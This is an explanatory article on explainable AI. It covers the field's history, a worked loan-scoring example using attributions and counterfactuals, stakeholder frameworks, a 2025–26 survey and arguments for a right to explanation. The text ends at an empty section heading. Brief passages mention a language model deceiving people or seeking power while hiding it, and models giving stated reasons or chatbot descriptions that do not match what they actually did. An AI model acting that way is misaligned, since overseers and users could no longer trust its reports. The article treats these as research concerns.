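# Explainable AI: what it is for, whom it serves and what remains unanswered

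## What explainable AI is and how explanations are made

Explainable AI (XAI) is the attempt to give people information that lets them understand why an AI system behaves as it does. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. When a bank trains a model on past loans, for example, the training procedure adjusts numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the records, without the bank specifying what makes a good borrower. A large model has so many of these numbers that nobody, including the bank's engineers, can find the reason for a prediction by reading them.

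A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot see, or cannot follow because they are too complex. Whether a model is a black box therefore depends on the person. A three-term formula is a black box to a bank's customer if the bank keeps it secret. A neural network is a black box to nearly everybody, even if its owner publishes every number in it. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points system that a loan officer can check by hand, is designed to be simple enough for people to follow its reasoning directly. A post-hoc explanation is information about a model's behaviour that someone produces after building the model, usually with a separate method. The bank can build the points system, or it can build the neural network and use a separate tool to explain it.

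Researchers disagree about what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean. Many treat them as synonyms, and ISO (2025), the international standards body, put both "explainability" and "interpretability" in the title of one technical specification. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve "XAI" for post-hoc methods and treat interpretable models as separate. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define XAI more narrowly as the use of a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance to explain a black box, and they add that such an explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They are critics of the field, and their definition assumes part of their case against it. A wider usage covers both interpretable models and post-hoc methods, which has the advantage of including the debate over whether to explain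 black boxes or replace them within the field. Despite its name, "mechanistic interpretability" is post-hoc work, because it studies networks that nobody designed for people to follow.

### From expert systems to language models

Programs that give advice have had to explain it since the 1970s. MYCIN, a program from that decade that advised doctors on infections, used if-then rules collected from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY to learn the purpose of the question. The program prints three facts already established about the organism, then the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism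 belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the larger goal behind that rule. Typing HOW brings up the grounds for an established fact, and in one case the printed answer is "You said so". Because the program printed the rule it was using, whether the explanation matched its reasoning was hardly in question.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The program could cite a rule but not justify it. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the people who wrote the rule had not entered this reason, so typing WHY could not retrieve it.

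Research on explanation then declined along with the expert systems it served. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, dates an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, though some work continued in tutoring programs and probabilistic reasoning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues and attributes its later popularity to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department.

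DARPA presented its XAI programme to prospective contractors in August 2016. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), describe the target user as an end user who depends on a system's decisions, and list questions such a user would ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" They also set out three technical routes. "Deep explanation" meant modifying neural networks to learn features people can understand, "interpretable models" meant learning more structured or causal models, and "model induction" meant inferring an explainable model from any black box. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Afroogh and colleagues hold that the programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left interpretable models as something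 of an afterthought. If so, the outcome differed from the plan in the slides, which presented interpretable models alongside the other two routes.

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same year. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the regulation includes a "right to explanation" that made XAI a compliance matter for companies, though the extent of any such right is legally disputed.

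Language models have since changed what there is to explain. A credit model computes a score from a few facts, while a language model can respond to any text with more text, and nobody knows how to build an interpretable one. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but concede that post-hoc methods are often the only ones available for language models.

### One refused loan, explained twice

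Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

*S* = 20 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 15 × missed payments in the past year + 2 × years at the current address

The bank approves a loan at 50 points or more. An applicant earns €2,500 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 50 − 15 + 6 = 41, so the bank refuses the loan. The formula is an interpretable model, so it is easy to check explanations against it. But the applicant sees only the refusal, so to her the formula is still a black box.

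A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. These shares are always relative to a baseline, which the bank has to choose. If it chooses the average applicant, who earns €3,000, has missed 0.5 payments and has lived at one address for five years, the baseline score is 60 − 7.5 + 10 = 62.5. That is 21.5 points more than the score of the woman the bank refused. Because the formula is a weighted sum, each input's share of the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average.

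| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | 2.5 | 3 | 20 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −15 | −7.5 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Total | | | | −21.5 |

In most models, the contributions of the inputs are harder to separate. If a missed payment counted for more at low incomes, part of the gap would come from the two inputs jointly, and someone would have to decide how to divide it between them. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from game theory. It changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change it makes to the output. In practice it estimates this average, because the number of orders quickly becomes unmanageable as inputs are added. For the bank's formula the order makes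 no difference, so SHAP would return the figures in the table.

These figures show the applicant that her income did most to put her behind the average applicant, followed by the missed payment and then the address. They do not show her where the pass mark lies, or that she fell short of it by 9 points rather than 21.5. They are also a poor guide to what she should change. The missed payment accounts for only 7.5 points of the gap because the average applicant has half a missed payment, but a clean record would have gained her 15 points. The bank could also have drawn quite different shares from the same formula by using another baseline.

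A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A program searches for such a change, usually a small one. Here the applicant needed 9 more points to reach the threshold of 50. Another €450 a month would have brought her to exactly 50, and with no missed payment she would have scored 56. Four and a half more years at the same address would also have been enough.

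These statements are easier to use, and the applicant can understand them without knowing the formula. But she doesn't learn how the inputs weigh against each other in general, or whether 15 points is a reasonable penalty for one late payment. She also doesn't learn whether she can make the change herself. She cannot undo the late payment, only wait until it is more than a year old. Someone must also choose which counterfactual to give her, since several are true at once. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that tells an applicant she would have qualified with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but does not tell her that she would also have qualified if she were a man.

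Both kinds of explanation describe the model, but people easily mistake them for explanations of the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An applicant may earn points for years at an address only because people who stay longer at one address have tended to repay. Staying longer would then raise her score without making her more likely to repay.

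### Other kinds of explanation

*Local surrogate models.* A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one only near a single case. LIME, the best-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A linear surrogate of the bank's score would recover the weights 20, −15 and 2. With a neural network, the coefficients hold only near the one applicant and depend on how the method makes its copies.

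*Examples and training data.* A bank can also show a loan officer similar past applicants and what became of their loans. Training-data attribution looks for the past cases that shaped the model. The direct method is to delete one record, retrain the model and see how far the applicant's score moves. Retraining a large model for every record would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model instead. A bank might discover that its penalty for missed payments comes from a few unusual records. Few researchers work on this. Moshkovitz and colleagues sorted 617 explainability papers that three leading machine-learning conferences published in 2023 and 2024, and found data attribution in 2% of them, against 18% for feature attribution. These percentages are rough because they used a language model to sort the papers, and it agreed with their own reading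 on 88% of a small sample.

*Concept-based methods.* These methods describe a model's behaviour in terms most people understand, rather than in single pixels or numbers inside the network. For example, a researcher may collect pictures of stripes, find the pattern of activity inside the network that goes with them, and measure how much the output changes when that pattern grows stronger. A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to represent the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few components from a large set. People then look at the inputs that activate each component and try to name it. Concept-based methods were the most common topic in the same survey, at 31%.

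Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They switch a part off, or copy its activity from one run into another, and check whether the output changes. By repeating this, they can trace a route from input to output through the parts that matter. In the survey, 19% of papers fall into this category, with much overlap with work on sparse autoencoders, which often supply the parts. The resulting account can be very complex, and it is more useful to someone studying the model than to a refused applicant.

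*A language model's own account.* The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought") or give its reasons afterwards. It generates this text like any other, a word or part of a word at a time, and nothing in that process forces the stated reasons to match the computation behind the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can at least affect it, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, while reasons given afterwards cannot.

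### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

The attribution and the counterfactual above are local explanations, which concern one output. A global explanation concerns the whole model. For the bank's score, it is the formula together with the pass mark, and anyone who has the formula can work out the explanation of every decision. A complex model's global explanation can't be worked out from local ones, because €450 more a month may change the decision on one application and make no difference to the next. The users in DARPA's slides wanted both kinds. "Why did you do that?" calls for a local explanation and "When do you fail?" for a global one, and no number of answers to the first question will answer the second. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* makes much the same point, that reasons for a particular case do not give a user the general information about how the system works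 that she needs to predict it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, draws a similar line between "explanation accuracy" and being "meaningful", although people can understand an explanation without believing it. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant who had recently changed jobs would probably accept that explanation. If the bank told her instead that three years at her address had lowered her score by four points compared with the average, she might find the explanation absurd even though it was true. She could not tell which reason was real without access to the model.

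## Who asks for explanations and what they want

An applicant refused a loan is one of several people with a reason to ask how the bank's model works. The loan officer who reads her score may want to know when to overrule it, and the engineers who built the model want to find its mistakes. Researchers disagree about how to group these people and whether grouping them is a good way to find out what they need.

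### Five classes of stakeholder

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) sort stakeholders into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Their regulators include the lawyers, politicians and ethicists who shape the rules as well as the officials who enforce them. Their literature search found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that claim explanations serve some aim. They list 29 such aims, or desiderata, and link each to the classes most likely to hold it. They link one aim, security, to all five classes, and the table lists the other 28.

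| Class | In the loan example | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Loan officer | Autonomy, confidence, control, learning to use the system, effectiveness, efficiency, privacy, safety, satisfaction, scientific insight, trust, usability, usefulness |
| Developers | The model's engineers | Accuracy, finding bugs, effectiveness, efficiency, performance, robustness, transfer to new settings, verification |
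| Affected people | Applicant | Fairness, informed consent, ethical conduct |
| Deployers | The bank's managers | Acceptance, legal compliance, safety, trust |
| Regulators | Financial supervisor | Acceptance, accountability, fairness, informed consent, ethical conduct, responsibility, transparency, trustworthiness |

Affected people have the shortest list, with only three aims. Regulators share all three, and none is to challenge a decision or obtain a better one. Privacy appears only under users, although in the example the bank holds the applicant's data. Part of the reason may be how Langer and colleagues built the table. They note that their classes come mainly from computer science research, and that where a publication did not say who held an aim, they assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense.

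Most of the publications asserted that explanations serve these aims without testing it. On trust, Langer and colleagues cite 78 works, of which 67 contain no test. Of the other 11, two found that explanations had an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Tests appear in three of the 34 works on fairness, two of the 25 on accountability and none of the 35 on legal compliance. The table therefore records what researchers expected explanations to do. It isn't evidence that explanations do these things, or even that the people in each class hold the aims listed for them. Langer and colleagues agree that whether people hold these aims still needs empirical study.

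### From a method to a satisfied want

Langer and colleagues propose that an explanation helps someone reach one of these aims in three steps. A method produces information about the system, the information helps the person understand the system, and that understanding affects how far she achieves her aim. Context affects both how much she understands from the information and how much that understanding helps her.

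Suppose the applicant wants to get the loan next time. The bank runs a counterfactual search and tells her that she would have passed with no missed payment. She understands that the late payment will stop counting once it is a year old, so she can keep up her payments and apply again then. If the bank had given her the feature attribution instead, she would have learnt that income did most to put her behind the average applicant. Although this is true, it might have led her to spend the year looking for a better-paid job when she only had to wait.

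The loan officer instead wants to know when the score is likely to be wrong. Langer and colleagues expect that users who want to calibrate their trust will need to know when the system's outputs are reliable and when they are misleading. For the bank's score, that might mean a record of how often applicants with each score repaid, and of the kinds of applicant for whom the score predicts badly.

The regulator wants to know whether the bank treats groups of applicants fairly, so she needs a global explanation rather than a local one. She may never use the system herself. Langer and colleagues suggest that in such cases a developer or an expert user can obtain the information and explain it to her. That person has to understand the system first, and if he works for the bank, the regulator also depends on his honesty.

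When an explanation fails, the chain helps locate the fault. The bank could show the applicant a made-up application and ask her to predict the decision. If she can't, she has not understood the model, and the bank should change what it tells her or how it tells her. If she predicts correctly and is still unhappy, more explanation is unlikely to help, because her complaint is about the formula.

Context affects how much explanation people want and how well it works. Langer and colleagues cite research suggesting that technical detail can help an expert developer but hinder a novice, and that people understand less from the same information when they are short of time. People also ask for more information after a bad outcome than after a good one. In a study by Kizilcec that they cite, explanations affected people's judgments of a decision's fairness only when the result had violated their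 expectations. A bank that tested its explanations on successful applicants might wrongly conclude that the explanations make no difference.

The chain is a conceptual model that Langer and colleagues applied to hypothetical scenarios but did not test. A bank can use it to decide what to ask about an explanation, but not which method to choose.

### Being fair and being able to tell

Langer and colleagues also distinguish two things a person may mean by wanting a fair system. She may want the system to be fair, which they call the substantial side of the want, and she may also want to be able to tell whether it is fair, which they call the epistemic side. They argue that explanations can contribute to the epistemic side of every want, but only sometimes to the substantial side.

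In the bank's formula, each year at the current address earns two points. Suppose this lowers the scores of younger applicants, who move more often. A regulator with the formula and the bank's records could measure the effect by comparing the scores of younger and older applicants. She would then know whether the formula was fair, but nobody's score would change unless the bank changed the formula, either by choice or because she required it.

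The applicant is in a worse position. Her counterfactual concerns only her own application, so she cannot learn from it whether other people get the same treatment. Even if the formula were perfectly fair, she would have no way of knowing. She might also come to believe it is fair because the bank gave her a plausible but unfaithful explanation. That would not satisfy her wish to know whether it is fair, since she would be no better able to tell a fair formula from an unfair one.

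For the loan officer, the two sides sometimes coincide, and the explanation itself then supplies part of what she wants. Langer and colleagues say that users aim, among other things, to retain their autonomy. The more the officer understands about what the score takes into account, the more freely she can decide whether to follow it.

Their treatment of trust is less convincing. They observe that a person who learns about a system's weaknesses may trust it less, and count this as a loss on the substantial side. But in their own table the aim is to calibrate appropriate trust. If the loan officer had relied on the score too much, she needed to trust it less, and this is a loss only for a bank that wants its staff to follow the score regardless.

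### Roles, knowledge and goals

The five classes are one of several such lists. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) had earlier proposed four communities: developers, theorists who study how neural networks work, ethicists concerned with fairness and accountability, and users. They define users broadly. If an insurance company uses an AI tool to price its policies, the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the clients are all users. The refused applicant would therefore be in the same class as the loan officer, although they add in a footnote that people subject to a decision might belong with the ethicists instead, depending on how much power they feel they have.

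Preece and colleagues link the communities to different kinds of explanation. Developers and theorists mostly want to check that a system is built correctly, so they need information about its inner workings. Users and ethicists mostly want to check that it does the right thing, and post-hoc explanations, such as similar examples, are often more useful to them. Preece and colleagues admit that this risks overgeneralising. In the loan example, a regulator is checking whether the system does the right thing, but needs to see the formula to decide whether points for years at an address are fair.

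They also suggest that a single layered explanation could serve everybody. Their example is a wildlife-monitoring system that labels a photograph "gorilla". The first layer, mainly for developers and theorists, highlights the parts of the image that mattered most. The second attaches meanings to those parts to show that they are features of a gorilla. The third, mainly for users and ethicists, adds examples showing that the system does not label pictures of people as gorillas.

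Lists of roles vary with their purpose. The transparency standard IEEE P7001, as summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), names end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, but not developers.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against inferring people's needs from their roles. A "consumer" of a diagnostic system could be a doctor or a patient, who know different things and make different decisions. An auditor and a developer may want the same detail about single cases. The paper also rejects the common alternative of ranking people from novice to expert in machine learning, because it ignores what people know from experience.

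Instead they describe a person's knowledge and her needs separately. Knowledge may be formal, like the theory in a textbook, instrumental, like skill with a tool, or personal, like memories and values. It may concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. As for needs, almost everybody has two long-term goals, to understand the model and to trust it. Below these come seven objectives:

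- to debug or improve the model
- to ensure that it complies with rules
- to decide how to act on its output
- to justify such actions to others
- to find out how one's own data are used
- to learn about the subject of the data
- to contest a decision

People pursue these objectives through smaller tasks, and one task can serve several objectives. For example, evidence that a particular score is unreliable can help the loan officer decide how much weight to give it and help the applicant contest it.

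On this view, the refused applicant can also help to find errors in the system, which Langer and colleagues treat as an aim of developers. She probably knows nothing about machine learning, but she may know that she missed the payment because the bank failed to process her transfer, which the engineers could not see in their data. Suresh and colleagues also point out that lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest decisions about other people. They credit their reading in law for two objectives that earlier surveys had missed: contesting a decision and finding out how one's data are used. The short list for affected people in Langer and colleagues' table may therefore reflect the literature they searched more than what applicants want.

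Suresh and colleagues give the example of a loan system. They argue that an explanation of its output is incomplete unless it covers the social background, such as redlining, the American practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, often Black ones. This is a demanding standard. The history of redlining may explain why the data look as they do, but it is not part of what the model computes, so somebody would have to add it.

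Suresh and colleagues' objection to roles is sound when it comes to needs, but a role also determines what a person can do with an explanation. The applicant may know that her missed payment was the bank's fault, but only the bank can correct the record, and a regulator may be able to force it to. Roles are also hard to avoid in practice. Suresh and colleagues note that their objectives tend to arise at different stages, from developing a model to living with its effects, and that ordering them by stage could reintroduce the old roles. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) even lists their framework as one that combines role with experience of machine learning, the two things they set out to avoid.

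The two sides also disagree less than their labels suggest. Langer and colleagues accept that one person can belong to several classes, and that novice and expert developers may want different things. Their classes are a reasonable way to check that nobody has been left out, but a poor way to guess what any one person wants to know.

### People's own questions

Instead of guessing what people want explained, researchers can collect the questions they ask. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) began with nine types of question that existing explanation methods, or plain facts about a system, could answer. Four concern the system in general: how it works, what data it learned from, what its output means and how well it performs. The other five concern a particular output: why it occurred, why something else did not, what would happen if the input changed, what would have to change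 to get a different result, and what could change without affecting the result. In the loan example, the applicant would want to know what would get her approved. With no missed payment, she would have scored 56, which is enough for approval. She might then ask how much her income could fall before the bank refused her again, and the answer is €300 a month.

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM, and extracted 170 questions that users ask. Their categories already covered 124 of these. They set aside another 22 that were specific to one product, such as a request for an article summary, and derived five new forms of question from the remaining 24.

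On these figures, the categories cover most of what people ask. But the questions came from designers at one company, who were reporting what their users wanted to know. And a question counts as covered if it fits a category, even if no method can answer it to the satisfaction of the person who asked.

The designers' accounts of why people asked for explanations are more revealing. One designer worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted the reason for a predicted delay so they could decide what to do next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. Another designer worked on a tool for doctors, who disliked explanations of the system's rationale. They already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that decision.

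Users of the supply-chain tool want to know why a delivery is delayed. A feature attribution describes the model, and it gives them the cause of the delay only if the model's inputs include that cause. Martens and colleagues warn about this confusion between the model and the world in the case of credit, and here it arises from a sensible question.

The designers named many factors that affect which questions people ask. Liao and colleagues group them under users' motivation, their stage in using the system, the type of algorithm or data, the nature of the decision, and the type of user. A person's role is only one of several characteristics in the last group. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the approach into a procedure in which design teams first collect users' questions and then choose explanation techniques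 to answer them. The paper demonstrates the procedure on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

Interviews with stakeholders support this. Winikoff and colleagues report that Hoffman and colleagues interviewed people in a range of roles and found that their viewpoints sometimes shifted to those of another role. The interviewees wanted to know about a system's biases, assumptions and limits as well as its reasons in particular cases, and they found unusual cases especially useful. They also saw a benefit in access to the developers and to practitioners they trusted. No explanation method provides such access, although it resembles the human go-between that Langer and colleagues suggest for regulators.

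### A survey of 400 people

If needs cut across roles, people in different roles should give similar answers to the same questions. For their preprint *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) to end-users, "builders" who develop AI or put it into products, and policymakers. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026 and covered transparency, which is broader than explanation. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features and reported whether a generative AI tool they used offered each one. Six were features people might encounter while using a system, such as source citations, plain-language explanations and indicators of the system's confidence in an answer. The other seven concerned governance, such as independent audits and information about training data.

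End-users, builders and policymakers all said that accuracy and the protection of personal data matter most in using these tools. End-users chose accuracy more often than the others did, builders were more interested than end-users in how the system works, and policymakers cared more than the other groups about knowing that an output came from AI. The groups differed far more in what they thought they were getting from the tools.

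| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Mean importance of the features (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Mean share reporting a feature as available | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Mean gap, main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Mean gap, figure note | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |

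The gap is the importance rating, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, minus the percentage who reported the feature as available. Smith and colleagues give two different figures for the builders' mean gap without explaining the difference, but both are roughly half the end-users' mean gap. A gap of 35 means little by itself, because a rating and a percentage measure different things. Comparing the groups is safer, because the three groups' importance ratings were almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from reported availability.

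Confidence indicators had one of the largest gaps in every group. The smallest gaps were 4 points for policymakers, on source citations, and 7 for builders, on privacy information, while end-users had no gap below 20. Differences in awareness of documentation may help explain this. Developers publish model cards and system cards, which describe a system's training, tests and limits, but only 29% of end-users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers.

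Priorities also shifted with the situation. Smith and colleagues first had everyone imagine asking a chatbot a harmless question (where the magnetic north pole is) and choose the three most useful features. End-users then imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who chose a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Builders imagined choosing a model for a product, and the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers imagined researching a briefing and showed no such shift towards governance features.

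The rise from 12% to 44% may not be due to higher stakes alone, because the wording of the option also changed. For the north pole question, the statement limited the system to educational study support, while for the headache question it was advice to see a medical professional, which is useful in itself. Besides facing different stakes, the builders were choosing a product rather than judging an answer.

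Plain-language explanations were the most popular feature in the north pole scenario, where 74% of respondents chose one. In the example they saw, the chatbot said it had reviewed several sources and selected the one with the strongest scientific consensus. It is unclear whether respondents would still want such explanations if they knew that the chatbot may not have done what it described.

The way respondents were recruited limits how far the figures apply to other people. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their own professional networks. They report in the main text that most builders came from Prolific, but in an appendix that most came from the networks. The appendix also lists four respondents outside the three groups, for a total of 404. Builders and policymakers who know AI researchers may well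 be better informed about documentation than their colleagues. About two-thirds of the sample lived in the United States or South Africa.

Smith and colleagues measured perceived availability and did not check which features the tools had. They also left out "I don't know" answers, and 121 of the 400 respondents gave no usable answer about independent audits. They interpret the gaps as a sign that builders have more power over which features exist, but the simpler explanation that builders know where to look fits the data equally well. Smith and colleagues offer much the same explanation for privacy information, which 80% of builders and 66% of end-users reported as available.

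The survey also has no group for people like the refused applicant. Unlike its end-users, who chose to use a chatbot and could ask it another question, she did not choose the bank's model and may never see it. The survey therefore cannot show what she would want to know or how much of it she could get.

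## Two cases for explanation: usefulness and obligation

People who want AI systems to be explainable give two reasons. One is that explanations are useful. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, a loan officer, engineer or applicant who understands the model can do something better than before. The other is that the bank owes the applicant an explanation, even if it improves nothing, because the decision matters a great deal to her. The two reasons usually lead to the same conclusion, and many people give both. They lead to different conclusions when an explanation helps nobody, or when something easier to provide helps just as much.

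Both reasons apply to more than one kind of stakeholder. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), builders ask whether a system works and whether it complies with equality law, while the people subject to its decisions ask what they could do differently next time and whether they are being treated fairly.

### Explanations as tools

A loan officer who sees only a score has to guess when to overrule it. Suppose the score gives the right decision in 90 of every 100 applications, and she overrules it in ten. If she picks the ten at random, she can expect to correct one wrong decision and reverse nine right ones, which leaves 82 right. If the score was wrong in six of her ten, she ends up with 92 right. Overruling the score improves the results only if she is right more than half the time she does it, and she cannot work out from an overall accuracy figure which applications to pick.

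An explanation might help the officer recognise a wrong score. She may have seen a record showing that the applicant's missed payment was the bank's fault. If she also knows that the score takes off 15 points for any missed payment, whatever the cause, she can tell that this score is wrong and by how much. Psychologists would say she has a good mental model of the system. Martens and colleagues quote the psychologist Johnson-Laird, who described understanding as "having a working model of the phenomenon in your mind". Hoffman and colleagues, who studied explanation for DARPA's programme, expected a good explanation to correct the user's mental model, and a correct mental model to lead to better decisions and appropriate trust.

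Developers usually judge a model by training it on some of their records and counting how often it is right about the rest, but this test can miss mistakes. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) retells a case in which Caruana and colleagues examined a model that had learned from hospital records to predict complications from pneumonia. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. This was true in the records because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and received faster and more focused treatment. Other records from the same hospitals would show the same pattern, so the model would pass the usual test. But a hospital that relied on it to decide who could go home would be withdrawing the treatment that had kept those patients alive. A doctor who could read what the model had learned about asthma would spot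 the mistake at once.

Accuracy on test data shows how often a model is right about cases like those it learned from, but not what the model relies on, so it gives little warning of where the model will fail. Selbst and Barocas observe that practitioners know this and distrust such tests, yet still treat them as the main way to justify using a model.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about language models in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the texts it may receive. Amodei worries that a model could learn to deceive people or seek power, and that watching its behaviour would not be enough to rule this out, since a deceptive model would hide what it was doing. He hopes mechanistic interpretability will become something like a medical scan, which could reveal such a problem before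 the model did any harm.

People may call an explanation useful even when it doesn't help the person who receives it. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations: catching errors in particular decisions, improving the model, learning over the long term, justifying decisions to people, and getting people to accept and adopt the system. The first three fit the argument so far. Acceptance is useful to the bank, but the loan officer gains from it only if the system deserves to be accepted.

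Anyone who values explanations as tools must be willing to give them up for better tools. The loan officer might do just as well with a list of the kinds of applicant for whom the score predicts badly, though the list would not explain how the score works. The hospital could have found the asthma problem by testing the model on patients who had received no special treatment, if it had records of any. Defenders of explanation can reply that nobody would have thought to look for those records before seeing what the model had learned. This is a good reply, but the explanation is then useful as a source of hypotheses, and there are other ways to get hypotheses, such as asking doctors which patients they treat differently.

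On this view, even an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters only as far as it helps the user. A rule of thumb that misdescribes the model but reliably helps the officer spot bad scores would be a better explanation than an accurate account she could not use.

The claim that explanations are useful can therefore be tested by experiment. If it is true, users with explanations should make better decisions than both users who see only the output and users who get a simpler aid, such as a record of past errors. For developers, explanations should reveal faults that testing alone would miss or find later. Experiments that found no such advantage would be strong evidence against explaining a system for that purpose. Showing that users liked the explanations or felt that they understood would not support the claim.

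### A right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, to improve its schools. The ratings helped the city decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its design was a trade secret, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain, an objection that would stand even if IMPACT had rated every teacher correctly.

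Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares these teachers to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge or the rules. She argues that people in such positions have a moral right to an explanation. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she understands a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. A limit qualifies if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and costs no more than everyone could reasonably accept. Her argument has five premises:

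1. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes.
2. This interest carries great moral weight in institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot reasonably avoid.
3. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
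5. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.

It follows that decision-makers in these institutions must give explanations to the people they decide about, who can demand them.

The abilities in the first premise depend on one another. The refused applicant can spend a year improving her record only if she knows what the bank looks for, and the effort makes sense only if she can get the bank to correct its mistakes. The second premise limits the right to certain institutions, such as courts and welfare offices, which have power over people who did not choose to deal with them. Vredenburgh also includes private institutions that hand out something too important for people to realistically go without, which is why her argument covers banks. Inside such institutions, some people set the rules for others, and nobody knows everything about how the rules work, so people need a way to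 protect themselves against unfair or badly informed decisions. A familiar example is punishment, which is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the law.

As for the third premise, Kafka's novel shows that an institution can be opaque without computers, and Vredenburgh applies her argument to human bureaucracies too. But algorithms make the threat more pressing. For instance, online platforms can automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

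The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because people can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US agency that handles them. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but one piece of evidence was enough to support a complaint. Evidence is also easier to provide than explanations, and a regulator could obtain it by auditing employers.

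Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. Suppose an employer rejects someone because of her credit score. Unless she learns that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, she will not know that there is anything to object to. She may also need to be told that credit scores are poor evidence of trustworthiness.

This shows that evidence alone is often not enough for an ordinary applicant. It does not quite show that she needs an explanation, because a lawyer might help her as much. Vredenburgh's best answer is that the lawyer would also need the employer's reasons to win the case, though Behm's father did not need them to file a complaint.

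### How much the bank owes

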